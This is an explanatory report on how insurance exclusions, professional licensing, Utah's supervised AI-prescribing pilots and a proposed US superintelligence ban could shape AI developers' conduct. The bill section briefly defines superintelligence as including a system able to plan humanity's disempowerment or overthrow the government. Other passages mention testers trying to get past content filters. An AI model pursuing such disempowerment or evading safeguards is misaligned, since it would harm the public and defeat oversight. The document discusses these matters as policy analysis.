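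Purchasing rules also affect only companies that want the buyer's business. The Pentagon's decision did not stop Anthropic from selling Claude to anyone else, and the federal government did not act as a single buyer for long. On 27 October, about a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation, the GSA expanded its own agreement with Anthropic. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies would get 40% off their use of Claude, with no minimum purchase.

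## Liability insurers and generative AI

Many companies and public bodies will not buy software from a supplier that lacks liability insurance. This insurance pays the compensation a supplier owes to people it has harmed, and usually its legal costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes two common kinds of policy as "practically a prerequisite" for AI developers that want business customers. By refusing cover, an insurer could therefore put pressure on a developer that breaks a ban. But the exclusions that US insurers have introduced since January 2026 remove cover for generative AI in general, including lawful uses.

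### How an insurer can influence a developer

A company that sells an image generator may want insurance against lawsuits from people depicted in images its users make. The insurer can charge less if the company blocks requests to undress people in photos, or make the block a condition of cover. It can also have testers try to get past the block, and refuse to insure the company if they succeed. If someone later sues, the insurer may be able to refuse to pay if it finds that the company had switched the block off.

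Insurers have gone to court to cancel policies over false answers from customers. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel an Illinois electronics manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had given false answers about its use of multi-factor authentication (a login check that needs more than a password). The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

Insurers try to prevent harm because they expect to pay for it. Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that American car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbag mandates. These insurers benefited when fewer people were hurt. An insurer that would never have to pay for a violation has much less reason to prevent it.

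### Crimes and fines

Insurers often cannot pay for deliberate violations. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, section 533 of the Insurance Code exempts insurers from covering a loss that the insured caused by a "wilful act", but not one caused by negligence. In *J.C. Penney Casualty v. M.K.* (1991), the state's Supreme Court ruled that this section barred a man's home insurance from covering his sexual abuse of a child, even if he had not meant to harm her.

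Section 533.5 also forbids insurance for criminal fines and for penalties that public prosecutors obtain under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. Other American states have their own rules, and EU countries differ on whether a company can insure against regulatory fines.

These limits help fines deter developers from breaking the law. A developer insured against fines would already have paid its premium, so it would lose little more by breaking the law. But the limits also mean that an insurer loses nothing when a regulator fines its customer. Trout accepts that people who cause harm cannot insure intentional attacks or misuse, and that insurers "will never replace the police".

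A ban therefore matters to an insurer mainly when an accidental or negligent violation leads to a lawsuit for damages, or when the policy covers the cost of responding to an investigation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless the law also makes them liable for those costs.

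The maker of a general image generator fits this description, because its filter might fail despite honest efforts. A nudification site falls outside it because the harm it causes is deliberate and its customers do not ask for proof of insurance.

### The standard exclusions

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI-related losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the way ordinary policies covered hacking losses 20 years ago, before insurers excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

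The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They amend the commercial general liability policy, whose two main parts are Coverage A, for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy.

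| Form | What it removes when the loss arises from generative AI | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Coverage A and Coverage B | A chatbot gives a customer dangerous instructions for using a saw |
| CG 40 48 | Coverage B only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work | AI-written code makes a heater catch fire after its sale |

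The forms define generative AI as a learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images, audio, video or code. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that even incidental use, including use of another company's tool, may trigger an exclusion. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of an employer that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If an AI output contributes to a worker's injury, the insurer may refuse the claim.

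The scope of an AI exclusion depends largely on the words "arising out of". If an engineer asks a chatbot to summarise a safety manual, the summary omits a warning and an accident results, an insurer could argue that the accident arose out of generative AI. The engineer's employer could reply that it arose out of a failure to read the manual. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, written for policyholders, points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. According to Insurance Journal, there was still no leading court case on the AI exclusions in July 2026.

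Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but one AI error could cause many claims at once. Lyons imagines a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, producing thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have little past data from which to price this risk. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, argues that without them an insurer might refuse to cover a customer at all. With the exclusions, a bakery that uses a chatbot for its advertisements can keep its cover for customers who slip on the floor.

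#### Who has adopted them

By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents. By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states.

These records do not show how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer can file a form and then attach it to many policies or to none. Lam said in July that he did not know how many insurers were using the ISO forms. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

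#### Broader exclusions

Berkley also wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. Its definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. That could include a spam filter or a credit-scoring system. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that several insurers have introduced absolute exclusions, including in policies that cover claims by employees. Cyber policies still provide the most stable cover for AI risks.

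According to Lathrop GPM, some absolute exclusions apply to regulatory investigations and alleged violations of AI laws, among other matters. Because an allegation is enough to trigger the exclusion, a developer that had obeyed a ban might still have to pay its own lawyers to prove it.

### Losing cover without breaking the law

The ISO exclusions apply based on the technology that caused the loss, whether or not anyone broke the law. A lawful writing assistant is generative AI, so CG 40 47 removes cover for the harm it causes. Software that scores call-centre workers' voices for anger is illegal in the EU, but it may fall outside the exclusion because it sorts recordings instead of creating content, although an insurer could argue that a score is a "response". The standard general liability policy already excludes Coverage B injuries that arise from the policyholder's own crimes, so the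 new forms mainly affect policyholders who have not committed a crime.

A developer whose policy has the exclusion loses the cover whether or not it obeys a ban, so its insurer doesn't reward it for obeying. It has to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to be careful if it has enough money to lose. It might also stop using generative AI for minor tasks, much as a military contractor might drop Claude to avoid any dispute with the Pentagon. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants policymakers to help create an insurance market that speeds up the adoption of AI.

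An exclusion can influence a company only if the company has noticed it. Erin Kenneally, interviewed by Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, believes that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and that many have lost AI cover. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem.

### Policies that require testing

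Several start-ups hope to replace the missing cover, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. AIUC's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, combines an audit with technical tests. Armilla assesses a model before arranging cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London, and its policy can pay for losses if the model later performs worse than expected. Both companies therefore have to learn about the product, whereas an insurer that uses the CG 40 47 exclusion does not.

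A developer can show the certificate or policy to customers who don't know whether to trust its product. This could make testing worthwhile even if it did not reduce the premium. Testers could also check for some banned functions, for example by asking an image generator to undress a person in a photo. It is harder to test whether a customer will use a voice analyser on callers or on staff.

Fenwick describes policies that expressly cover AI as early-stage and not yet widely adopted. These policies may also cover only the situations they list. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found that no "admitted" product, meaning one from an insurer licensed by the customer's state, was available to replace the lost cover. Other insurers can still sell replacement cover through the surplus lines market, which handles unusual risks and gives them more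 freedom over terms and prices.

Insurers usually price such policies individually, so there is little public information about how much a good test result lowers the price. Trout gives ranges for ordinary policies. A year's cyber cover typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout, and cover for technology companies' professional errors costs 0.3% to 3%. A $10m policy would therefore cost $5,000 to $50,000 for cyber risks, or $30,000 to $300,000 for professional errors. These ranges are wide enough to allow a large discount for safe products, but the differences may mostly reflect customers' size and line of business.

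### When insurance makes a developer more careful

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 3% chance each year of owing $100m in damages. Tests costing $1m a year would lower the chance to 1%. This would reduce its average damages by $2m a year, so the developer pays for the tests. If an insurer then agrees to cover the whole loss for a fixed premium, the tests no longer save the developer money, and it may drop them.

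The insurer can restore the incentive by charging $3m to a developer that skips the tests and $1m to one that runs them (ignoring the insurer's costs and profit). It can also refuse to cover a developer that does not test. But this only makes the developer as careful as it was before it bought insurance.

Trout starts by asking why a company might have been too careless without insurance. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's controls correct enough of that carelessness to outweigh the moral hazard the cover creates. Trout calls this a "net regulatory effect".

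#### Companies that cannot pay

The best-known reason for a company to be careless is that it is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. If the developer in the example has only $20m, the tests reduce its expected loss by 2% of $20m, or $0.4m, so it will not spend $1m on them. The victims bear the rest of the risk. An insurer that would have to pay the full $100m has a reason to offer the $2m discount, which makes the tests worthwhile for the developer.

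The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because the premium and the tests together cost $2m a year, while going without both costs it $0.6m on average. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. Trout cites environmental studies in which companies with few assets took too little care and compulsory insurance improved the results.

Insurance covers damages only up to the policy's limit. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes that a company has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm once the damages would already bankrupt it and exhaust its insurance. The article proposes punitive damages as another way to deter companies from taking such risks.

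Trout used to think the main problem with leading AI developers was that they were judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court might award, but he changed his mind. He estimates that a company could buy at most about $20bn of commercial cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets, so a $20bn judgment would not bankrupt them. It might have bankrupted several AI start-ups in mid-2025, when Trout collected his figures. Some of his figures are out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2bn, but the company reported $14bn in February 2026.

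He also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20bn in cash to cover accidents. He thinks overconfidence and the race for market share matter more. Safety research also benefits competitors that did not pay for it, so each company does too little. If one developer caused a disaster, the whole industry's reputation would suffer, as the nuclear industry's did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

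#### A compulsory policy and a shared insurer

Trout wants the government to require a few leading developers to insure themselves against specific catastrophes, for at least about $2bn each. The policies would have to cover attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological weapons, which insurers would normally exclude. A broader rule that made thousands of companies buy $100m policies would do less good, because insurers would spend little time on each customer and would probably exclude the worst risks.

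Insurers may not want to sell the larger policies. The insurers Trout spoke to might charge 6–10% of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and he expects a shortage of cover much above $500m. At the same rates, a $2bn policy would cost $120m to $200m a year. The upper figure is about 1.4% of Anthropic's February revenue, so the price alone would not necessarily rule out such a policy.

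Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The developers would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a lot to lose and a reason to monitor the others and share the cost of safety research. Trout sees this monitoring as the advantage of a mutual, and admits that pooling does not spread rare catastrophes very well. If the developers refused to form one, the government could make insurance companies cover them jointly.

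The nuclear industry uses both arrangements. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual, while American Nuclear Insurers is a joint venture of insurance companies. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to the results. Trout also credits nuclear insurers with good judgement about rare accidents. In the 1970s they expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, while the estimate in a government report was one per 20,000 years.

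A nuclear plant changes much more slowly than an AI model, so an inspector's findings stay useful for longer. A single insurer for the whole industry might also prefer low safety standards. Courts in negligence cases often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so the insurer could save money by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout recognises this problem and prefers liability without fault, which would make the insurer pay even if every developer was equally careless.

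Trout is now a research fellow at AIUC. He completed the research before joining, and AIUC did not fund it, but the company could gain from rules that make AI developers buy insurance or pass audits. Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, also argues for a mutual insurer in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). It would enforce standards and review incidents. Such an insurer might require compliance with the law, including any future ban on superintelligence, as a condition of cover.

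### The lesson of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff expect insurers to do little for AI safety. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance, in the hope that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the cyber insurance market grew but did little to strengthen customers' security.

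Cyber insurers lacked reliable data because companies kept many attacks secret, and old data became less useful as attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

They also struggled to tell which customers were secure. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication and have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers that demanded thorough inspections risked losing customers to less demanding competitors. Most therefore set prices by revenue and industry, so better security did not earn a lower premium.

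Some insurers found it easier to limit lawsuits than to prevent attacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how they brought lawyers in early, partly to keep information about an incident from people who might sue. This also made it harder to learn which safeguards had failed. An AI insurer might similarly accept a written policy against banned uses, because such a policy helps in court even if nobody follows it.

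Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are public and may become frequent enough to provide good data. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports before harm occurs.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and generally agree on some basic requirements. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Testers can also attack a live AI system cheaply, which they cannot do with a nuclear plant. Even a premium based only on a company's size might discourage a developer from expanding recklessly, because it rises as the company grows.

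This last argument does not help much with a ban. A developer pays the same size-based premium whether it builds a lawful voice analyser or a banned one. Multi-factor authentication is a more encouraging precedent, because an insurer can require a simple safeguard without calculating exactly how much risk it removes. An insurer could similarly require a filter against undressing requests, but it would have to keep testing the filter as users found new ways around it.

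Both sides want more public information about incidents but disagree about whether insurers would do enough with it. The record of cyber insurance supports Schwarcz and Wolff's view of ordinary competitive insurance, the kind most AI developers can buy. Trout's strongest examples come from specialised insurers with a few large customers, and no such insurer yet exists for leading AI developers.

### How the largest developers insure themselves

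Leading AI developers carry much of their own risk. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. One source told the Financial Times that the amount was much lower, but all its sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what multibillion-dollar lawsuits might cost.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025) reports that OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. OpenAI discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives. A captive can help a company save for future claims, but it is a poor check on the company's behaviour because the same managers control both. Trout would not let developers use one to meet his proposed requirement.

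Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In the filing, made before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can pay. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) adds that the company's current policy may not provide "sufficient coverage". Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every serious risk in such filings, but Aon's head of cyber risk had also said that insurers lacked enough capacity for model developers.

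An insurer has limited influence over a developer if it covers only a small part of the developer's possible losses. If OpenAI lost $300m of cover, it would still have its investors and customers. A start-up that needs a $5m policy to sign its first hospital contract would be much more likely to accept an insurer's conditions.

### Whether insurers have passed on a ban

There is no documented case of an insurer requiring an AI developer to obey a particular ban, or of a developer removing a banned function to get cover. Insurance applications and policies are usually private, so such a case could exist without outsiders knowing.

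Insurers' response to Illinois's biometric privacy law is a precedent for the AI exclusions. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the insurer West Bend Mutual had to defend a tanning salon that a customer had sued over its handling of her fingerprint data. The policy excluded violations of certain statutes, but the court read this exclusion as covering laws on unwanted calls, faxes and emails, not biometric privacy. Many insurers then added exclusions that named biometric privacy laws. Salons with such a policy still had a reason to obey the law, because they would have to pay any claim themselves.

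## Professional licensing and AI in health care

On 1 August 2025 Illinois made it illegal to offer AI therapy to the public. The law extends an older rule that only people with a state licence may practise as therapists. A therapist who breaks the rules can lose that licence, but the company behind a general chatbot such as ChatGPT can't be punished this way because it doesn't have one. Utah instead uses its licensing system to let selected companies' AI do some of a doctor's work for a limited time and under supervision.

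### What Illinois forbids

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* bars individuals and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy in the state, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. These professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors, may use AI only to assist them.

| What a therapist might use AI for | Illinois rule |
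|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and reminders | Allowed |
| Transcribing a session to write notes | Allowed with the client's written consent |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Allowed if the therapist reviews and approves it |
| Detecting a client's emotions | Forbidden |
| Talking to a client as part of therapy | Forbidden |

Consent has to be specific, so a client who clicks "agree" on general terms of use has not consented. The therapist remains responsible for everything the AI produces.

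The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. Wellness apps such as Calm remain legal, according to The Express Tribune. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on therapists' use of AI do not apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the Act would also bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

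The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act does not specify how to count violations. If a company gave AI therapy to 1,000 people in Illinois, the maximum fine would be $10 million if each person counted as a violation, or $10,000 if the whole service counted as one.

### Why a licence matters more than the fine

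The Act mentions only the fine, but IDFPR also licenses therapists and could treat a violation as unprofessional conduct. States routinely discipline licensed professionals. A monthly list from the Utah Department of Commerce (2025) includes a nurse who surrendered her licence that November and cannot reapply for five years, and another whose licence the state suspended indefinitely. Nothing suggests that either case involved AI.

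Suppose a therapist earns $80,000 a year and could earn $45,000 in another job. Losing their licence for five years would cost them $175,000, more than 17 times the maximum fine for one violation. Even a 10% chance of losing it has an expected cost of $17,500, which is probably more than the therapist would save by letting a chatbot talk to clients between sessions.

Clinics also have financial reasons to obey the law. Health insurers usually pay only for treatment by licensed clinicians, so a clinic that billed them for a chatbot's sessions might have to return the money and could lose its contract. Its malpractice insurer might also refuse to cover an illegal service. The law firm Baker Botts advises therapy providers in Illinois to list the AI tools they use, update their consent forms and have a person review any clinical output.

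These restrictions put little pressure on the makers of general chatbots. Someone who describes panic attacks to ChatGPT and receives breathing exercises may be getting a service that improves mental health, but the company can reply that it never offered therapy. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reports that many of the state laws do not cover general chatbots that companies don't market for therapy.

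### What changed in Illinois

No fine under the Act had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Enforcement depends on complaints, according to the Daily Herald, and IDFPR's secretary, Mario Treto Jr., declined to discuss specific examples. A user who likes an AI therapist is unlikely to complain about it, so the department may never hear of many violations.

The app Ash blocked users in Illinois soon after the state banned AI therapy. Its maker had called it "the first AI designed for therapy", as AEI, an American think tank, points out, so it would have been hard to deny that the app offered therapy. The message to Illinois users blamed "misguided legislation" and urged them to email their legislators. The law is the best explanation for the block, given its timing and location, even though the company also wanted to turn users against the law.

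Earkick stayed in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that much about the law was "very muddy". The company had at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist, then adopted the word because users were searching for it. In September 2025 it dropped therapy and medical terms again, replacing "Your empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care".

There is no sign that Earkick changed what the chatbot does. Baker Botts had advised developers not to market their products as "therapy" unless a licensed professional would supervise the products' use. A company may be able to keep a product's function and change its label, as with a voice analyser that scores "engagement" instead of enthusiasm. The label still matters, because a person in serious trouble may be less likely to mistake a self-care app for treatment. But the Daily Herald raises the question of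 whether a disclaimer would be enough to comply, and no known ruling has settled it.

General-purpose chatbots do not appear to answer people in Illinois differently. In October 2025 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, but it did so worldwide, after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide had sued the company. Its usage policies from that month forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is involved. OpenAI said the rule was not new and that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed.

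### Nevada and the later bans

Nevada acted first, in June 2025. Like Illinois, it bans products that claim to provide mental health treatment. Its maximum fine is higher, at $15,000, but the difference matters little to a large company, and there is no evidence that general chatbots changed more in Nevada than in Illinois.

By November 2026, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had similar bans (Ruder 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). The seven states have only about a tenth of the US population, so a company can block users in all of them and keep most of its market. If California joined them, that share would more than double. A bill there would ban advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra 2026, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set*). The bill's author, State Senator Steve Padilla, wants to let AI support clinicians but not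 practise psychotherapy. Ibarra also found a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that offered advice above a disclaimer, in smaller type, telling users to treat everything it said as fiction.

Large technology companies are trying to influence these laws. They want safety rules that exempt some of their key products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026). If they succeed, more states could adopt rules that bind a small therapy app but not the chatbots most people use.

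Older licensing laws may apply to some of those chatbots. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, for practising medicine without a licence. In *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, Ruttenberg connects the case with characters that posed as psychiatrists and urges every state to follow Pennsylvania. A company that calls a character a psychiatrist is easier to pursue under these laws than one whose general assistant discusses depression.

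### Utah's supervised exceptions

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with a company to relax a state rule for up to 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. For medical products, this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks, and doesn't license AI to practise medicine.

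In December 2024, Utah made an early agreement covering ElizaChat, an app for teenagers' mental wellness. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes a 30-day period for the company to correct the app if it held conversations that require a therapist's licence. Illinois could fine a company for the same conversations.

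#### Prescription refills

Utah's first agreement on prescribing let an AI from the company Doctronic handle refills of drugs that a clinician had already prescribed. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot.

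The board only advises the state, which refused its request. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a physician was still approving every refill. But the state has tightened the terms. Doctronic now needs 250 refills in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, to qualify for the next phase, in which physicians check refills after the AI has issued them. The state also removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the list.

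Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians over the first five months, although the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but lacked strong evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

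#### First prescriptions for acne

The acne pilot goes further, because the AI can start a treatment. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and is due to last a year. Adults in Utah use a Nolla Health app that assesses pictures of their faces along with clinical information and can prescribe creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month.

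Physician supervision loosens in three stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives a different schedule from the state's general description of pilots that start new treatments.

| Stage | Nolla's pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology and Bruce | The state's general description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
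| 2 | Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample every week | Physicians review at least 10% every month |

The state's description also sets a test for leaving the first stage. Physicians must agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases, over hundreds of cases, and the AI must never have missed a "hard stop", a condition that requires it to refuse or call in a person. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use. If the true agreement rate were exactly 96%, the AI would still have about a 15% chance of falling below 95% over 300 cases.

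### How the permission shapes the product

Nolla's AI can select only from treatments the state has approved in advance, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must turn away or refer minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a human physician at any hour. A company building a general medical chatbot would be unlikely to adopt all these limits voluntarily.

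Each prescription goes out under the name and licence of a human physician, who must still meet the usual professional standards or risk losing that licence. The state waives only its own enforcement of the rules named in the agreement, so an injured patient can still sue. Before treating anyone, the company must have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, or be able to pay claims itself. Insurers that exclude generative AI could therefore keep a small company out of the programme. Doctronic has arranged a policy that covers its AI, according to IT Brief UK.

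The state can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, under the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The company would then have to follow the ordinary rules again. For a start-up whose product depends on the exception, losing it is a greater threat than a $10,000 fine, and the state can end the agreement without a hearing. Companies must also report to the state monthly, which gives officials information that IDFPR lacks when it waits for complaints.

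The staged reviews give Nolla a financial reason to make its AI reliable. If a physician's review cost $20 (an invented figure), a patient on the cheapest plan would have to subscribe for four months to pay for one. The company needs to reach the later stages to avoid reviewing every prescription. But the same pressure gives it a reason to prefer physicians who readily agree with the AI, so the reviewers' independence matters.

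Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration. The state says its agreements do not affect the agency's authority.

### Do the bans restrain the wrong companies?

In their message to users in Illinois, Ash's makers complained that the law had shut out specialised therapy apps but left alone the harmful general chatbots that legislators had meant to control. By some estimates, one in eight teenagers and young adults use chatbots for mental health advice. If Ash is unavailable, some of them may turn to ChatGPT or to a chatbot character called "Psychologist", which may be worse because their makers did not design them for treatment.

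The objection is more persuasive when it comes from researchers who test their product. A team at Dartmouth College ran the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. After eight weeks, people who used the chatbot had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who did not. A person monitored every interaction and stepped in if a response was harmful or not supported by evidence. Even with that supervision, a clinic in Illinois probably could not offer the chatbot, because the state prohibits therapists from letting AI talk to clients as part of therapy. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab leads the research, told Shastri that Illinois had no clear way for a developer to show that an app was safe and effective.

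The law's supporters reply that therapy apps were never accountable as therapists are. State Representative Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois law, said in the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* that "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability" could not replace the behavioural health system. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills on behalf of social workers, pointed out that the state would quickly shut down anyone who opened a shop falsely claiming to be a clinical social worker. He also called it "such a privileged position" to offer seriously ill people a bot because therapists are scarce. Social workers have a commercial interest in keeping AI out of therapy, but Hillman's comparison is a good argument against letting an untested app call itself a therapist.

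It is a weaker argument for banning a tested chatbot that a therapist supervises, and it doesn't show that Ash's former users are safer. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* makes this point, and nobody seems to have measured where those users went. Researchers could compare how people use general chatbots for mental health conversations in Illinois and in a neighbouring state without a ban, but only the chatbot companies have the data.

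Utah's approach would give a careful developer a way to show that its product works, but therapy would be harder to supervise than acne treatment. A physician can quickly check a prescription from a short list, while a therapist would have to read a whole conversation and judge replies nobody had approved in advance. Makers of general chatbots would have little reason to apply, since their products can already talk to people about their mental health without the state's permission.

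## The proposed US ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban building or deploying any AI system that outperforms people at most tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it in September 2026. It is still a bill, so any claim about its effects is a prediction.

Prosecutors would find defendants more easily than they do with nudification sites, because only a few large companies can afford to train the most capable models. But they would have to learn that a company was training a banned model and then prove that the model met the ban's definition. Suppliers, lenders and employees could help reveal a very large training run, though most of them could not tell how capable the model would be.

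### What the bill would do

The sponsors' early summary defined superintelligence more broadly than the bill they later published. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the published text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that only equalled human performance would therefore meet the summary's definition but not the bill's.

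A system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The early summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example.

The bill would immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the pause has no fixed end date, Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

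The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low by the standards of leading developers. Reaching it would take about 3.5 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their top 8-bit speed, and would cost $7m at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The pause would therefore affect many companies that have no prospect of building a superintelligence.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains that this means forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

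#### Status

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the bill as "forthcoming" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors released the text on 23 September, before the bill had a number. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

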